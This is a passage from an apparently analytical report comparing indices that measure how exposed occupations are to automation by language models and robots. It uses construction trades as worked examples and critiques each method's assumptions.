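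The 12% is too low for today's best models because it pools systems released between 2023 and 2025. It is too high in another respect, because a partly physical task counts as complete once its written part is acceptable. The construction sample is also small, with 665 ratings (133 scenarios with five answers each). But none of these problems is large enough to close a gap of 40 percentage points. The researchers say they do not claim rapid automation across all human work.

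### Scores that did consider machines

Frey and Osborne's 2013 study of computerisation covered all computer-controlled equipment, including robots. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing those they felt most sure about. They then trained a statistical classifier on nine O*NET ratings and applied it to 702 occupations. Two of the ratings covered dexterity, one covered cramped spaces, and the rest covered creative and social skills.

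The classifier's output is the probability that an occupation belongs with those the group labelled automatable. It is not the chance that robots will replace the workers by a particular date, although the study spoke of perhaps a decade or two. The building trades covered almost the whole range:

| Occupation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cement masons and concrete finishers | 0.94 |
| Roofers | 0.90 |
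| Construction labourers | 0.88 |
| Carpenters | 0.72 |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 0.35 |
| Electricians | 0.15 |

Cement masons are also among the 34 occupations in which Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks. The trade is near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of the other because the researchers assessed exposure to different machines.

The high figure for roofers is harder to defend. Roofers work on slopes and carry heavy loads up ladders, but none of the nine ratings covers heights, loads or differences between sites, and a roof is rarely cramped. Frey and Osborne did address variability, as they expected prefabrication to move a growing share of building work into factories, where conditions are easier to control. If they were right, machines in factories could take over much of a roofer's work.

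In a 2019 paper, the economist Michael Webb measured exposure using patents instead of expert judgement. He extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "recognize image", from patent titles and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task statements. A task scores higher the more often its pairs appear in patents for a technology, and an occupation's score is a weighted average of its tasks' scores. Webb built separate scores for robots, software and AI.

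Word pairs leave out the setting. "Drill hole" would match both a patent for a robot that drills metal sheets on a factory bench and an electrician's task of drilling into a concrete ceiling from a ladder. Patents also reflect what inventors worked on in the past. Sartor and colleagues point out that Webb's robot score mostly captures programmed machines for repetitive manufacturing tasks.

Even so, the robot score is a useful check on the software scores. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations with higher robot scores from Webb tended to have lower language-model scores, with the other earlier measures held constant. The same was true of occupations with more routine manual work and those with higher automation probabilities from Frey and Osborne.

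Other economists count the robots that firms have installed. In a 2020 study of American local labour markets, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo calculated each area's exposure from the growth of robots in each industry and that industry's share of local employment. An area with many car workers counts as highly exposed because car makers have installed many robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

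Unlike the other measures, installation counts cover machines that firms have bought. But they are recorded by industry, so an electrician who maintains a car plant gets the same exposure score as a welder there whose job a robot does. Construction scores low because building firms have installed few industrial robots. The counts do not show whether that is because robots cannot do the work, cost too much or have only just become capable of it.

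### Moravec's paradox

Robot researchers have a well-known reason to expect manual work to resist automation, called Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but hard or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *To study the phenomenon of the Moravec's Paradox* (2010) also credits the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky with developing the idea.

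The usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them very good at it. People find these things easy because the brain does the difficult processing unconsciously. Mathematics is too recent for selection to have refined it much, so machines can match people at it more easily.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned this explanation into a score. The reasoning is that long selection leaves people with similar levels of an ability, while recent abilities differ widely from person to person. Nearly everyone can pick up a cup, but few people can prove a theorem. A task on which people's performance varies a lot should therefore be easier for AI. Schaal added three more factors:

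- how much digital training data exists for the task
- how much tacit knowledge the task needs, meaning know-how that people cannot easily put into words
- how far the brain's methods outperform those of neural networks on the task

Three language models rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each of four factors. Schaal averaged the four ratings with equal weight and counted core tasks double in each occupation's score. Construction, maintenance and agriculture scored lowest. Riggers and power-line installers were among the five least exposed occupations.

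Schaal presents the index as a measure of how automatable work fundamentally is, which should stay valid longer than scores based on current technology. One reason to doubt this is that people may perform a task equally well either because evolution perfected the ability or because the task is easy. Almost everyone can stack boxes on a pallet, and so can a factory robot. Plastering a wall smoothly takes years to learn, and people differ greatly at it, so by Schaal's reasoning it should be easier to automate than stacking boxes.

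Two of the other factors change over time. The training data for a task grows as people record more of it, and robotics companies are now deliberately recording physical work. The brain's advantage over neural networks shrinks as the networks improve. A 2025 rating on either factor therefore describes the technology of that year, just as the scores Schaal hoped to improve on describe the technology of their time.

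The results also suggest that the index mainly measures suitability for language models. It correlates at 0.72 with the score of Eloundou and colleagues, and negatively with Webb's robot score and Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Schaal reasonably treats the 0.72 as support for using language models as raters, but a measure of automation in general should not agree so closely with a score that gives 0 to nearly every task that requires hands. Schaal also acknowledges that the examples in the instructions, such as debugging software as a case of abundant data, may have influenced the raters. One of the three models rated only about 60% of the tasks and tended to score any job with "technician" in its title too high.

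The paradox has held up better than the index. Loading a dishwasher or doing laundry is still harder for robots than handling legal documents is for language models. But the paradox is about how hard it is to reproduce human skill, and engineers can often change the task so that it doesn't need that skill. An automatic car wash, for example, cleans a car without imitating a person with a sponge.

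### From a low score to safety

The inference from a low exposure score to a safe job needs more premises than people usually state:

1. The occupation has a low exposure score.
2. A low score means that the technology in question can do little of the work.
3. No other technology can do much of the work either.
4. This will remain true for as long as the worker needs the job.
5. If machines can do little of the work in a job, the job is safe.

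It takes all five to conclude that the job is safe.

Stonemasons score low on exposure to language models, and language models can do little of their work. The low score does not show that no other technology can do it, because these scores cover only language models. Eloundou and colleagues found none of pile-driver operators' tasks exposed to language models, while Sartor and colleagues rank the occupation first among 774 for exposure to robots. That ranking does not establish that a robot can drive piles on a real site, though it does show that a score of 0 for language models is no evidence about robots.

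Patents and installation counts do cover robots, but they are weak evidence about the future because they record what inventors and firms did in the past. A robot that can handle new objects without reprogramming may be useful on sites where earlier robots were not. Moravec's paradox is the best support for the claims that manual work is hard for robots now and will remain so, since it gives a reason to expect such work to be hard for any machine. It is not enough on its own, because purpose-built machines avoid the difficulty and training methods keep improving.

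The final premise is also weak, because jobs disappear for reasons unrelated to how much of their work a machine can do. Prefabrication can reduce the number of roofers on a site even if no machine can roof a house. Anthropic found that during the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among workers with no observed exposure to AI than among the most exposed. Many of the unexposed workers had to do their jobs in person.

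The software scores are largely presented as measures of software only. Eloundou and colleagues said that their measure concerned language models and limited their conclusion about manual work to the present. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warns that an occupation with low exposure is not necessarily "safe from future technological change". A defender of the scores can therefore argue that the mistake lies with readers who take a statement about software as a statement about automation.

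In August 2026, BLS published exposure categories, from low to very high, to help people plan their careers. It sorted 831 occupations by combining five existing measures, including those by Felten, Raj and Seamans; by Eloundou and colleagues; and by Anthropic. None of the five covers robots, and three depend on the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues or the ratings it produced. The agreement about stonemasons is therefore partly the same judgement counted several times, and is weaker evidence than it may seem. BLS also notes that the three theoretical measures assume AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023.

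The distinction between software and robots is also becoming less clear. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote their instructions, they could reasonably assume that a language model was unable to do physical work. General-purpose models now write programs for robot arms and choose their movements, so a score of what these models can do might soon have to include some physical tasks.

The reply does not defend Schaal's index, which is meant to measure automatability in general. If robots turn out to do much of the work in construction and maintenance, the index will have been wrong.

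## Scoring occupations by the abilities robots would use

The method that Felten, Raj and Seamans used to measure exposure to AI can also measure exposure to robots if its ten AI applications are replaced with a list of things robots do. Seamans, Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson made this change to build the Robotics Occupational Exposure index, which ranks 774 US occupations. Construction is the most exposed job family in the index, although it is near the bottom of the software rankings.

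Lin, Jacobs and Duncombe (2024) had already used O*NET in *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace* to estimate how readily occupations could adopt "cobots", robots that work alongside people. Sartor and colleagues wanted a measure that covered robots of every kind, including those that don't exist yet. Their index concerns what robots might do if they learn to handle new tasks, objects and places.

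### Sixteen capabilities and 52 abilities

The researchers first collected 78 documents on robotics from universities, industry, governments and standards bodies. Google's Gemini model went through them one at a time and listed the categories of robot capability named in each, under instructions not to add any of its own. It then merged the lists into 16 capabilities, grouped into eight domains.

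| Domain | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Grasping and handling; dexterous in-hand manipulation; tool use; handling soft or unpredictable objects |
| Locomotion and mobility | Moving over ground; moving through air or water |
| Navigation and spatial awareness | Mapping and localisation; path planning |
| Perception and sensing | Vision and environmental sensing; touch and force sensing |
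| Cognition and planning | Reasoning about tasks |
| Human–robot interaction | Communicating with people; physical collaboration and assistance |
| Multi-agent behaviour | Coordinating groups of robots |
| System maintenance and autonomy | Self-monitoring and repair; carrying out missions independently |

Pairing each capability with each of O*NET's 52 abilities gives 832 pairs. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI, rated how closely the capability and ability in each pair were related, from 0 (no functional connection) to 4 (using the capability directly and centrally involves the ability). For example, dexterous manipulation got a 4 for finger dexterity, while moving through air or water got a 0. The model rated each pair 20 times, and the researchers divided the average by 4 to get a number x between 0 and 1.

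Adding up an ability's 16 values of x gives its total relatedness to robotics, r:

r = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆

Manual dexterity has a total of 7.00. The four manipulation capabilities contribute 1.00 each, physical collaboration contributes 0.97, and the other eleven capabilities together contribute about 2.

The rest of the calculation describes the job and follows the AI index. An ability's weight, w, combines its importance to the occupation (1 to 5) with the level required (0 to 7):

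w = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

The raw score is the weighted average of the 52 totals:

raw score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₅₂r₅₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂)

Finally, the researchers subtract the average raw score of all 774 occupations from each occupation's raw score and divide by the standard deviation. An average occupation therefore scores 0, and an occupation one standard deviation above the average scores +1. The published scores run from −2.38 to +2.11.

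### A machine operator and a plumber

In this invented example, a machine operator's job and a plumber's job involve only four abilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, both jobs require every ability at level 3.5, halfway up the scale, so an ability's weight is its importance divided by 10.

The operator's importance ratings are rounded from O*NET OnLine's *Pile Driver Operators*, a page on the US government's public website for the database. The website shows ratings from 0 to 100, and the formula in O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* converts them back to the original scale of 1 to 5. The 78 for control precision becomes 1 + 4 × 0.78, or about 4.1. The plumber's ratings for control precision and manual dexterity come from O*NET OnLine's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* in the same way. The plumber's other two ratings are made up.

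| Ability | Total (r) | Operator's weight (w) | w × r | Plumber's weight (w) | w × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial orientation | 11.75 | 0.30 | 3.525 | 0.20 | 2.350 |
| Control precision | 7.39 | 0.40 | 2.956 | 0.30 | 2.217 |
| Manual dexterity | 7.00 | 0.35 | 2.450 | 0.35 | 2.450 |
| Static strength | 3.51 | 0.30 | 1.053 | 0.35 | 1.229 |
| **Sum** | | **1.35** | **9.984** | **1.20** | **8.246** |
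| **Raw score** | | | **7.40** | | **6.87** |

Manual dexterity has the same weight in both jobs, but the operator scores higher because operating the machine depends more on spatial orientation, or knowing where you are in relation to your surroundings. Spatial orientation has the highest total of all 52 abilities.

The plumber's score depends partly on static strength, the force a person can exert to lift, push or carry. If the plumber switched to cast-iron pipe and the importance of strength rose from 3.5 to 5, the score would fall from 6.87 to 6.50. The heavier job would count as less exposed to robots, even though machines have long been better than people at lifting. This happens because an ability's total reflects how many kinds of robot capability draw on it, not how well a robot could supply it. Strength has a low total because few of the 16 capabilities involve it, and none is specifically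 about carrying heavy loads.

### Which jobs rank highest

Pile-driver operators rank first, followed by sewing machine operators, people who sew by hand, and logging equipment operators. Fifteen of the top 20 occupations consist mainly of running a machine or driving a vehicle, and airline pilots rank fourteenth. No plumbers, electricians, carpenters or roofers are in the top 20. Nearly all of the bottom 20 are university teachers, and teachers of foreign languages and literature rank last.

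The O*NET ratings help to explain why pile-driver operators rank first. These operators work levers and pedals to lift a pile into position and hammer it in, so their most important abilities include control precision, depth perception and coordinating several limbs. Robotics has high totals for control precision and depth perception. Plumbers need about as much manual dexterity as pile-driver operators, but trunk strength matters more to them, and robotics has a total of only 2.08 for it. The ranking doesn't depend on whether anyone has built a pile-driving robot.

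To compare job families, Sartor and colleagues rescaled their index and the language-model version of Felten, Raj and Seamans's index over the 682 occupations that appear in both.

| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | +1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transportation and material moving | +1.01 | −0.73 |
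| Production | +0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | +0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | +1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | +1.39 |
| Education and library | −1.45 | +1.02 |

Across all 22 families, the rank correlation between the two indices is −0.93, close to the −1 that would mean exactly opposite rankings. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which has developed separate measures of exposure to AI and robotics for its labour market, describes a similar split between cognitive and manual work. But some of the opposition in the American figures comes from the method, because both indices average over the same 52 abilities with weights from the same source. If AI relates mostly to the mental abilities and robots mostly to the physical ones, the two rankings will be nearly reversed.

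Exposure to robots falls as pay rises. Across 20 equal groups of occupations sorted by median wage, the average score on the robot index fell from +0.23 in the lowest-paid group to −0.65 in the highest-paid. The score fell more steeply with education, from +0.85 in occupations with the lowest requirements to −1.22 in those with the highest. Exposure to AI, by contrast, rises with both pay and education. Occupations with the smallest share of women averaged +1.11 on the robot index, and those with the largest share averaged −0.48.

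Creativity gave the steepest slope, from +1.29 in the least creative occupations to −1.07 in the most creative. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the slope comes from how the two measures are built. The researchers measure creativity as the share of an occupation's ability weights that goes to two mental abilities, and they also use those weights to calculate the robot score. An occupation with more weight on mental abilities has less left for physical ones, which lowers its robot score.

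The researchers also averaged the occupation scores within 250 industries, weighting by employment. Logging, trucking and coal mining scored highest, and legal services scored lowest. About 18% of workers are in industries that score more than half a standard deviation above the average, compared with 43% for AI. Each occupation has the same score in every industry, so an electrician in a car plant counts the same as one on a building site, even if their work differs.

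### Checks on the ratings

A language model supplied all 832 ratings, so Sartor and colleagues tested whether a different rater would have changed the results. The main index averages the ratings from four personas that they told the model to adopt: a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a workplace safety inspector. When they built a separate index from each persona's ratings, every pair of indices correlated above 0.998 across occupations. But the same model produced all four sets of ratings, so they could contain the same errors.

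Comparison with a second model, Qwen3-14B, is a better test. Its ratings of individual pairs agreed only moderately with those of GPT-OSS-20B, with a correlation of 0.81, but the two models' occupation scores correlated at 0.98. GPT-OSS-20B rarely gave a 3, and Qwen3-14B rarely gave a 4.

The researchers then rebuilt the index without any information about robots. They gave a total of 1 to each of the 19 abilities that O*NET classes as physical or psychomotor (concerned with controlling movement) and 0 to the other 33. The new ranking correlated at 0.93 with the original. Most of the ranking therefore comes from O*NET's data on how physical each job is, while the 78 documents and the model's ratings contribute much less. This also explains why the choice of persona or model hardly matters, since both affect a part of the calculation that has little influence on the order.

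Occupations that depend on spatial orientation or depth perception, such as piloting and air traffic control, score higher on the full index than on the simplified one because O*NET does not class either ability as physical. Dancers and fitness trainers score lower on the full index because stamina and several kinds of strength have low totals.

Seven people also rated 50 sampled pairs without seeing the model's ratings. Their averages correlated with the model's ratings at 0.76. They rated 82% of the pairs as more closely related than the model did, but they rated the seven pairs that the model had scored 3 or higher about half a point lower. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found a similar pattern of good ordering but wrong levels when language models graded AI answers to work tasks.

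This kind of error may not affect the ranking. If the model's ratings were all too low by the same amount, or all scaled by the same factor, every occupation's raw score would change in the same way and the standardised scores would stay the same. Errors on particular pairs are more serious, and a sample of 50 pairs and seven raters is too small to rule them out.

The index also agrees fairly well with other robot scores. Its rank correlation is 0.79 with Webb's patent-based score and 0.78 with Anthropic's index, which rates what existing robots can do. These correlations are somewhat reassuring, but any measure that separated manual from office jobs would probably correlate with all three.

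### Removing capabilities and whole domains

The researchers tested how much each capability matters by removing them one at a time and recalculating the index. Removing physical collaboration and assistance had the largest effect, but it moved the average occupation by only 2.5 percentile points. Removing movement over ground moved it by 1.9 points, and removing either grasping or task reasoning moved it by 1.5. Physical collaboration means supporting people or sharing physical tasks with them, so a high score may partly reflect work in which a robot would help a person rather than replace one.

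Touch and force sensing had the smallest effect, at 0.4 points. O*NET has no ability for touch, so a robot's sense of touch can affect an occupation's score only through other abilities, such as dexterity. The small effect therefore doesn't show that touch matters little to physical work.

Removing a whole domain had a much bigger effect. Removing all four manipulation capabilities from the index moved the average occupation by 11.6 points and replaced 36% of the occupations in the most exposed tenth. The effects of removing them one at a time add up to only 4.6 points. The four capabilities overlap so much that when one is missing, the other three still give high totals to the same abilities.

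Because of the overlap, the number of capabilities in a domain affects the scores. If Gemini had split manipulation into eight capabilities instead of four, manual dexterity would have received about 8 points from manipulation instead of 4, with no change in robots or jobs. Sartor and colleagues tested an alternative that averages the capabilities within each domain, so every domain counts equally. With this method, manual dexterity's total falls from 7.00 to 2.67, and the occupation ranking correlates at 0.95 with the original.

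When the domains are weighted equally, manipulation still has the largest effect, but its lead almost disappears. In the published index, removing locomotion and mobility moves the average occupation by 3.8 points, and removing manipulation moves it three times as far. With equal weights, the effects are 17.5 points for manipulation and 16.9 for locomotion and mobility. The published figures are weak evidence that manipulation matters much more than mobility, because the taxonomy has four capabilities for manipulation and two for locomotion.

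### Feasibility, combinations and sites

The rating model had instructions to assume that the robot already had the capability in question, and to ignore cost, reliability and what present-day robots can do. Dexterous manipulation would still get a 4 for finger dexterity even if no robot were capable of it. The index therefore would not change if robots improved, and it does not show which abilities robots are close to having.

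A job can score higher on this index because it is harder for a robot to do. The weight of each ability depends partly on the level the job requires, so manual dexterity, which has a high total, gets more weight in jobs that require an exceptional level of it. Dentists and oral surgeons, for example, score high on this index but near zero on Anthropic's.

The researchers acknowledge that their index treats capabilities as separable and cannot represent a task that needs several at once. For example, a plumber might stand on a ladder while holding a pipe overhead and soldering the joint. The formula adds up the contributions of balance, steadiness and dexterity in the same way whether the plumber uses them together or at different times, but a robot would need all three at once.

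The formula also leaves out the work site, using only O*NET's ability ratings even though O*NET records some working conditions. According to O*NET OnLine, 64% of plumbers work in cramped or awkward spaces at least once a week, and 43% spend all or nearly all their time on ladders, scaffolds or poles. O*NET OnLine also reports that 38% of pile-driver operators work in cramped spaces at least weekly, and that almost all spend less than half their time climbing or never climb. These figures would help distinguish the two jobs for a robot.

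A harder work site can indirectly raise an occupation's score, when it should lower it, by making some abilities more important. Suppose the hypothetical plumber moves from new buildings to old houses with confusing layouts, and the importance of spatial orientation rises from 2 to 3. The plumber's raw score rises from 6.87 to 7.25, so the index now rates the job as more exposed to robots, even though the old houses would be harder for a robot to work in.

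The job families show the same weakness. Construction scores +1.12, slightly above factory production at +0.98, even though most industrial robots are in factories. The two kinds of work require similar abilities, and ability ratings do not reflect that a factory can keep every part in the same position while a building site changes daily.

### An upper bound and a ranking

Sartor and colleagues address many of these objections in advance. They say the index is an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, and that it ranks occupations without giving an absolute level of exposure. On this reading, dentists' high score is not a flaw in the index, because a robot with every listed capability might well affect dentistry.

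The reply is fair about feasibility, but "upper bound" is hard to interpret for a standardised score. Construction's +1.12 is a position relative to other jobs, not a ceiling on the share of construction work that robots could do, because no point on the scale stands for none or all of the work. Exposure can also exceed the bound when machines do a job without the worker's abilities. Bank tellers score higher on Anthropic's index than on this one, probably because cash machines count and dispense money without anything like a teller's skills.

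Reading the index as a ranking is safer, at least for comparing manual work with office work, since that division held in every check the researchers ran. The order within manual work is much less certain. The high correlations in the checks cover occupations from pile drivers to philosophy teachers, and they can stay high even when the building trades change places. The five most exposed families all score between +0.92 and +1.12, which is too close to say that robots will reach one before another.

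The researchers propose repeating the calculation for different forms of robot, such as fixed arms, mobile platforms and humanoids, and combining the results with measures of technical readiness, cost and regulation. Separate scores for fixed and mobile robots would show more about mobility than the present index does. To account for site variability, the readiness measure would have to record where a robot can do the work, since a robot ready for a factory bench may be years from ready for an old house.

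## Scoring tasks by the setting a robot needs

Sartor and colleagues left the workplace out of their index, so a task scores the same in a factory as in an old house. In the other robot index of autumn 2026, which Anthropic published on September 30, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff graded job tasks by whether existing robots can do them and by how orderly the surroundings have to be. Their main finding is that robots can do three-quarters of the physical work in the US. About two-thirds of that work is possible only in places designed around the robot, which building sites rarely are.

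### Four grades

| Grade | Where existing robots can do the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere | Most general repair work |
| E1 | Only in a purpose-built setting | Assembly on a factory line |
| E2 | In a structured human workplace | Moving goods in a warehouse |
| E3 | In an unstructured setting | Driving on public roads |

*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, explains the grades using the production line, the warehouse and the road as example settings. An automated car wash also fits E1, because it works only inside a building made for washing cars. Each task gets one grade, for the most difficult setting in which a robot can do it.

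Scoring tasks by setting removes one ambiguity in the 0.5 for conduit in the first section's example. If a robot can do the whole task, but only in a building laid out for the robot, the task is E1.

A grade also covers the whole task, so strengths can't offset weaknesses as they do in an average. But it doesn't show the reason for the grade. A task that is E0 because it needs delicate fingers gets the same grade as one that is E0 because it needs a machine that can climb.

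The scale resembles Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's, but their grades describe the setting where a task is done, while the E grades describe the settings where robots can do it. Wiring a panel in an old house rates D3 on their scale because the setting is partly unpredictable. If robots can wire panels only on a production line, the task is also E1. A researcher would need both grades to see that robots can do the task, but not in the setting where it is done.

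The index covers about 19,000 tasks in roughly 900 occupations, and 최 reports that the researchers weighted the tasks by working time and the occupations by employment. To find the share of national working hours in a grade, they therefore need three numbers for each task:

share of hours in a grade = sum, over all tasks with that grade, of (occupation's share of employment × task's share of the occupation's time)

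A task that fills a quarter of the week in an occupation with 2% of all workers adds 0.5 percentage points to its grade.

### How the headline figure arises

Physical tasks take up 46% of all working hours in the US. Anthropic divides them roughly as follows:

| Grade | Share of all working hours | Share of physical working hours |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | 12% | 26% |
| E1 | 23% | 50% |
| E2 | 10% | 22% |
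| E3 | 1% | 2% |
| **Total** | **46%** | **100%** |

The headline counts a task if a robot can do it in any setting, which means adding E1, E2 and E3:

(23 + 10 + 1) ÷ 46 = 34 ÷ 46 ≈ 74%

Although the headline speaks of tasks, the 74% is a share of working time. Without E1, the count covers only work that robots can do in a workplace organised for people:

(10 + 1) ÷ 46 ≈ 24%

With E3 alone, it covers only work that they can do in irregular or changing places:

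1 ÷ 46 ≈ 2%

Rounding affects the last figure most, relative to its size. A share that rounds to 1% of all hours could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, so E3 could be between about 1% and 3% of physical work. The same rounding changes the 24% by only about two points.

Half of all physical work is in E1, and most of that half cannot be factory work. E1 accounts for 23% of all hours, while production jobs make up only about 6% of US employment, so even if production workers did nothing but E1 work, about 17 points would come from other jobs. Most E1 work takes place in kitchens, hospitals, shops, building sites and other places not designed for robots. For that work, the grade means that a robot could take over the task if someone moved the task or rebuilt the workplace.

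### Repair and construction

Packing is near the top of the index, and 최 reports that robots can do 97% of its tasks. General repair is near the bottom because, Anthropic says, present-day robots can do little of this work "even in highly controlled environments". Most of a general repairer's tasks are therefore in E0, so bringing the broken item to a workshop would not help the robot much. 최 attributes the low score partly to the fine handwork that repairs need.

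Anthropic's key findings include no figure for a building trade. Welding is the closest case, since welders work on steel frames as well as in factories. A robot with cameras and AI can do the manipulation needed to weld a seam. But 최 notes that welders also move large parts, climb ladders and inspect finished joints, and that automating these tasks too would cost much more than employing a welder. The other tasks mostly require mobility. Welders' exposure therefore depends on how much of their week they spend welding seams.

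The same reasoning suggests that scores will vary widely within construction. Carpenters, pipefitters and electricians cut, bend and assemble things, which machines could also do in a factory, so E1 could give them fairly high scores. A tradesperson who mostly finds and fixes faults would score low on every measure. On an ordinary construction site, though, robots might be of no use to either group.

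### Which count suits a building site

The headline figure of 74% is the wrong one for work that stays on site, because an E1 robot needs parts to arrive in known positions, on a level floor, with nobody in the way. A contractor could create these conditions for a few days by clearing a floor and marking out routes, but would have to do it again on the next floor and in the next building, whereas a factory owner pays for the preparation once and uses it for years.

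There is a good case for using the larger count, 74%, to estimate what a reorganised construction industry might automate. Builders already make wall panels and bathroom units in factories, and if more of the work moves there, E1 robots could do it. But lifting a finished wall panel into place and fixing it to an uneven foundation would still be site work.

For site work, whether to use the 24% or the 2% count depends on the stage of the job. Once an office tower has its floors, outer walls and working lifts, its interior is fairly similar to a warehouse, at least when few other crews are around. E2 robots might manage there, so the 24% count is reasonable. Work on a roof, in a trench or in a cupboard under the stairs needs E3 robots. Rivière and Denain describe construction sites in general as unstructured and always changing, which suggests using the 2% count for most site work.

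Both figures cover all physical work in the US, so neither is an estimate for construction. The E3 figure is especially hard to apply to construction because driving probably accounts for much of that 1% of hours. Driving is the standard example of E3 work, and drivers are among the most exposed workers. A road is unstructured because other people behave unpredictably, but it is also smooth, mapped and wide enough for the vehicle. A robot taxi doesn't have to climb stairs or feel its way behind a pipe, so its success is evidence that machines can cope with a changing scene, but little evidence that they could work in a cellar.

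The electrician from the first section is an example of how much the count matters for a single trade. Suppose that robots can drill ceiling holes in any orderly building (E2), can mount conduit and connect wires only in a factory (E1), and can't trace faults at all (E0). These grades are made up, and the working weeks are the same as before.

| Task | Grade | Mixed work | New office tower | Repair calls |
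|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill anchor holes in ceilings | E2 | 15% | 40% | 5% |
| Mount conduit and pull cable | E1 | 35% | 40% | 10% |
| Connect wires at panels and sockets | E1 | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Trace and repair faults | E0 | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| **Robots can do it in any setting** | | **80%** | **95%** | **40%** |
| **In a structured workplace or harder** | | **15%** | **40%** | **5%** |
| **In an unstructured setting** | | **0%** | **0%** | **0%** |

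By the headline method, the electrician who answers repair calls is 40% exposed, but if the calls are all to old houses, a robot could take over none of the week's work today. For the tower electrician, a robot could take over 40% of the week's work today, compared with a headline figure of 95%.

For mixed work, the calculation needs one more number, which is the share of each task's time that workers spend in places the robot can handle:

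usable share = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₙmₙ

Here s is a task's share of working time and m is the fraction of that time spent in suitable places. If the electrician does two-thirds of the ceiling drilling in orderly new buildings and never works in a factory, the usable share is 0.15 × 2/3, or 10%. O*NET has no data on m. The E scale describes how much variation the robot can handle, but a measure of site variability also requires data on how much variation workers encounter, which are still missing.

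### Adding language models

Anthropic also combined robots with language models and found that about 80% of working time is exposed to one or the other. Robots account for 34 percentage points of that time, so language models must add at least 46 points of work that robots cannot do.

This is nearly all of the non-physical work, which takes 54% of hours. If language models are no help with the 12 points of E0 work, they must reach 46 of those 54 points, or about 85%. The unexposed fifth would then be the 12 points of E0 work and 8 points of non-physical work. Anthropic describes the unexposed work similarly, as highly interpersonal or dependent on physical skills that robots lack. Language models may help with part of the E0 work, for example by suggesting why a boiler has failed, in which case they reach a little less of the non-physical work.

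The combined figure has the same weakness as the headline robot figure, because 23 of its 80 percentage points come from E1. Without them it would fall to 57%, or to 47% if only E3 robots were counted. Both are minimums, since a language model may also help with some of the excluded tasks.

The 80% figure also combines two meanings of exposure. A robot has to be able to perform the task, while a language model usually only has to halve the time it takes. A technician who uses a chatbot to find a fault in half the time still has to drive to the house and replace the part. The figure therefore includes both work that machines could take over and work that people would still do, but faster.

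Even within software, theoretical exposure can be a poor guide to actual use. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, yet Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. In Anthropic's March 2026 study of observed exposure, occupations whose tasks appeared more often in Claude's automated work had slightly weaker official forecasts of job growth to 2034, by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure. The theoretical ratings alone showed no such relationship. An earlier measure, mentioned in the study, classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later most of them had kept growing healthily.

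Having 80% of hours exposed also doesn't mean that 80% of jobs could be automated. The March study cites the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who argue that in jobs where every step has to go right, AI may affect employment only once it can do all of the tasks. A job with 80% of its hours exposed would still need someone for the other 20%. On a building site, that 20% could easily be work that requires a person to be there all day.

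### Checks on the grades

The index agrees fairly well with the ranking of Sartor and colleagues and with past declines in wages and employment, which is some evidence that it is generally plausible. Its large E1 share also fits the independent review by Epoch AI, which found that developers still had to fine-tune their models on data from each of the harder tasks to get the best performance.

None of these checks tests the boundaries between the grades. Moving every E1 task into E2 would raise the share for ordinary workplaces from 24% to 74%, but the index would correlate just as well with past job losses if it still separated drivers and packers from nurses.

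The grades also differ in what would prove them wrong. A grade of E1, E2 or E3 means that some robot can do the task, and one well-documented machine is enough to support that. E0 means that no robot anywhere can do it, so a rater who has not heard of a specialised machine will grade the task too low. A rater who accepts a polished demonstration as proof of general ability will grade it too high. Both mistakes are likely on building sites, because many construction robots are obscure single-task machines and their makers often publish videos shot on clean floors.

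Asking more raters would not necessarily expose such errors. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes a check of an AI exposure index that used language models to label tasks. Where the new labels disagreed with older ones, the researchers asked three other leading models and four people to choose between them without knowing which was which. They declined to use the results as evidence, partly because the older labels had been put together from occupation averages and matched the original task ratings only loosely, with a correlation of 0.63. The judging models also dated from 2026 and worked from the same instructions, so their agreement might show only how 2026 models label tasks under those instructions.

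The same paper describes a better test, which would sample disputed tasks at random, present the two labels in both orders, and use people with experience of the occupation. A panel for the E grades would need electricians and plumbers who know the sites, along with engineers who have run robots on them.

### When the order is right and the level is wrong

A rater can sort tasks correctly from easiest to hardest and still put the boundaries between grades in the wrong place. This is a known weakness of language models, which researchers now routinely use to grade task lists as long as O*NET's. Lyu and Thompson compared scores from 33 set-ups of language-model judges, from six model families, with 4,501 ratings by people who had worked in the relevant occupations. The models and the human raters scored AI-written answers from the survey by Mertens and colleagues, where a score of 7 out of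 9 counted as acceptable.

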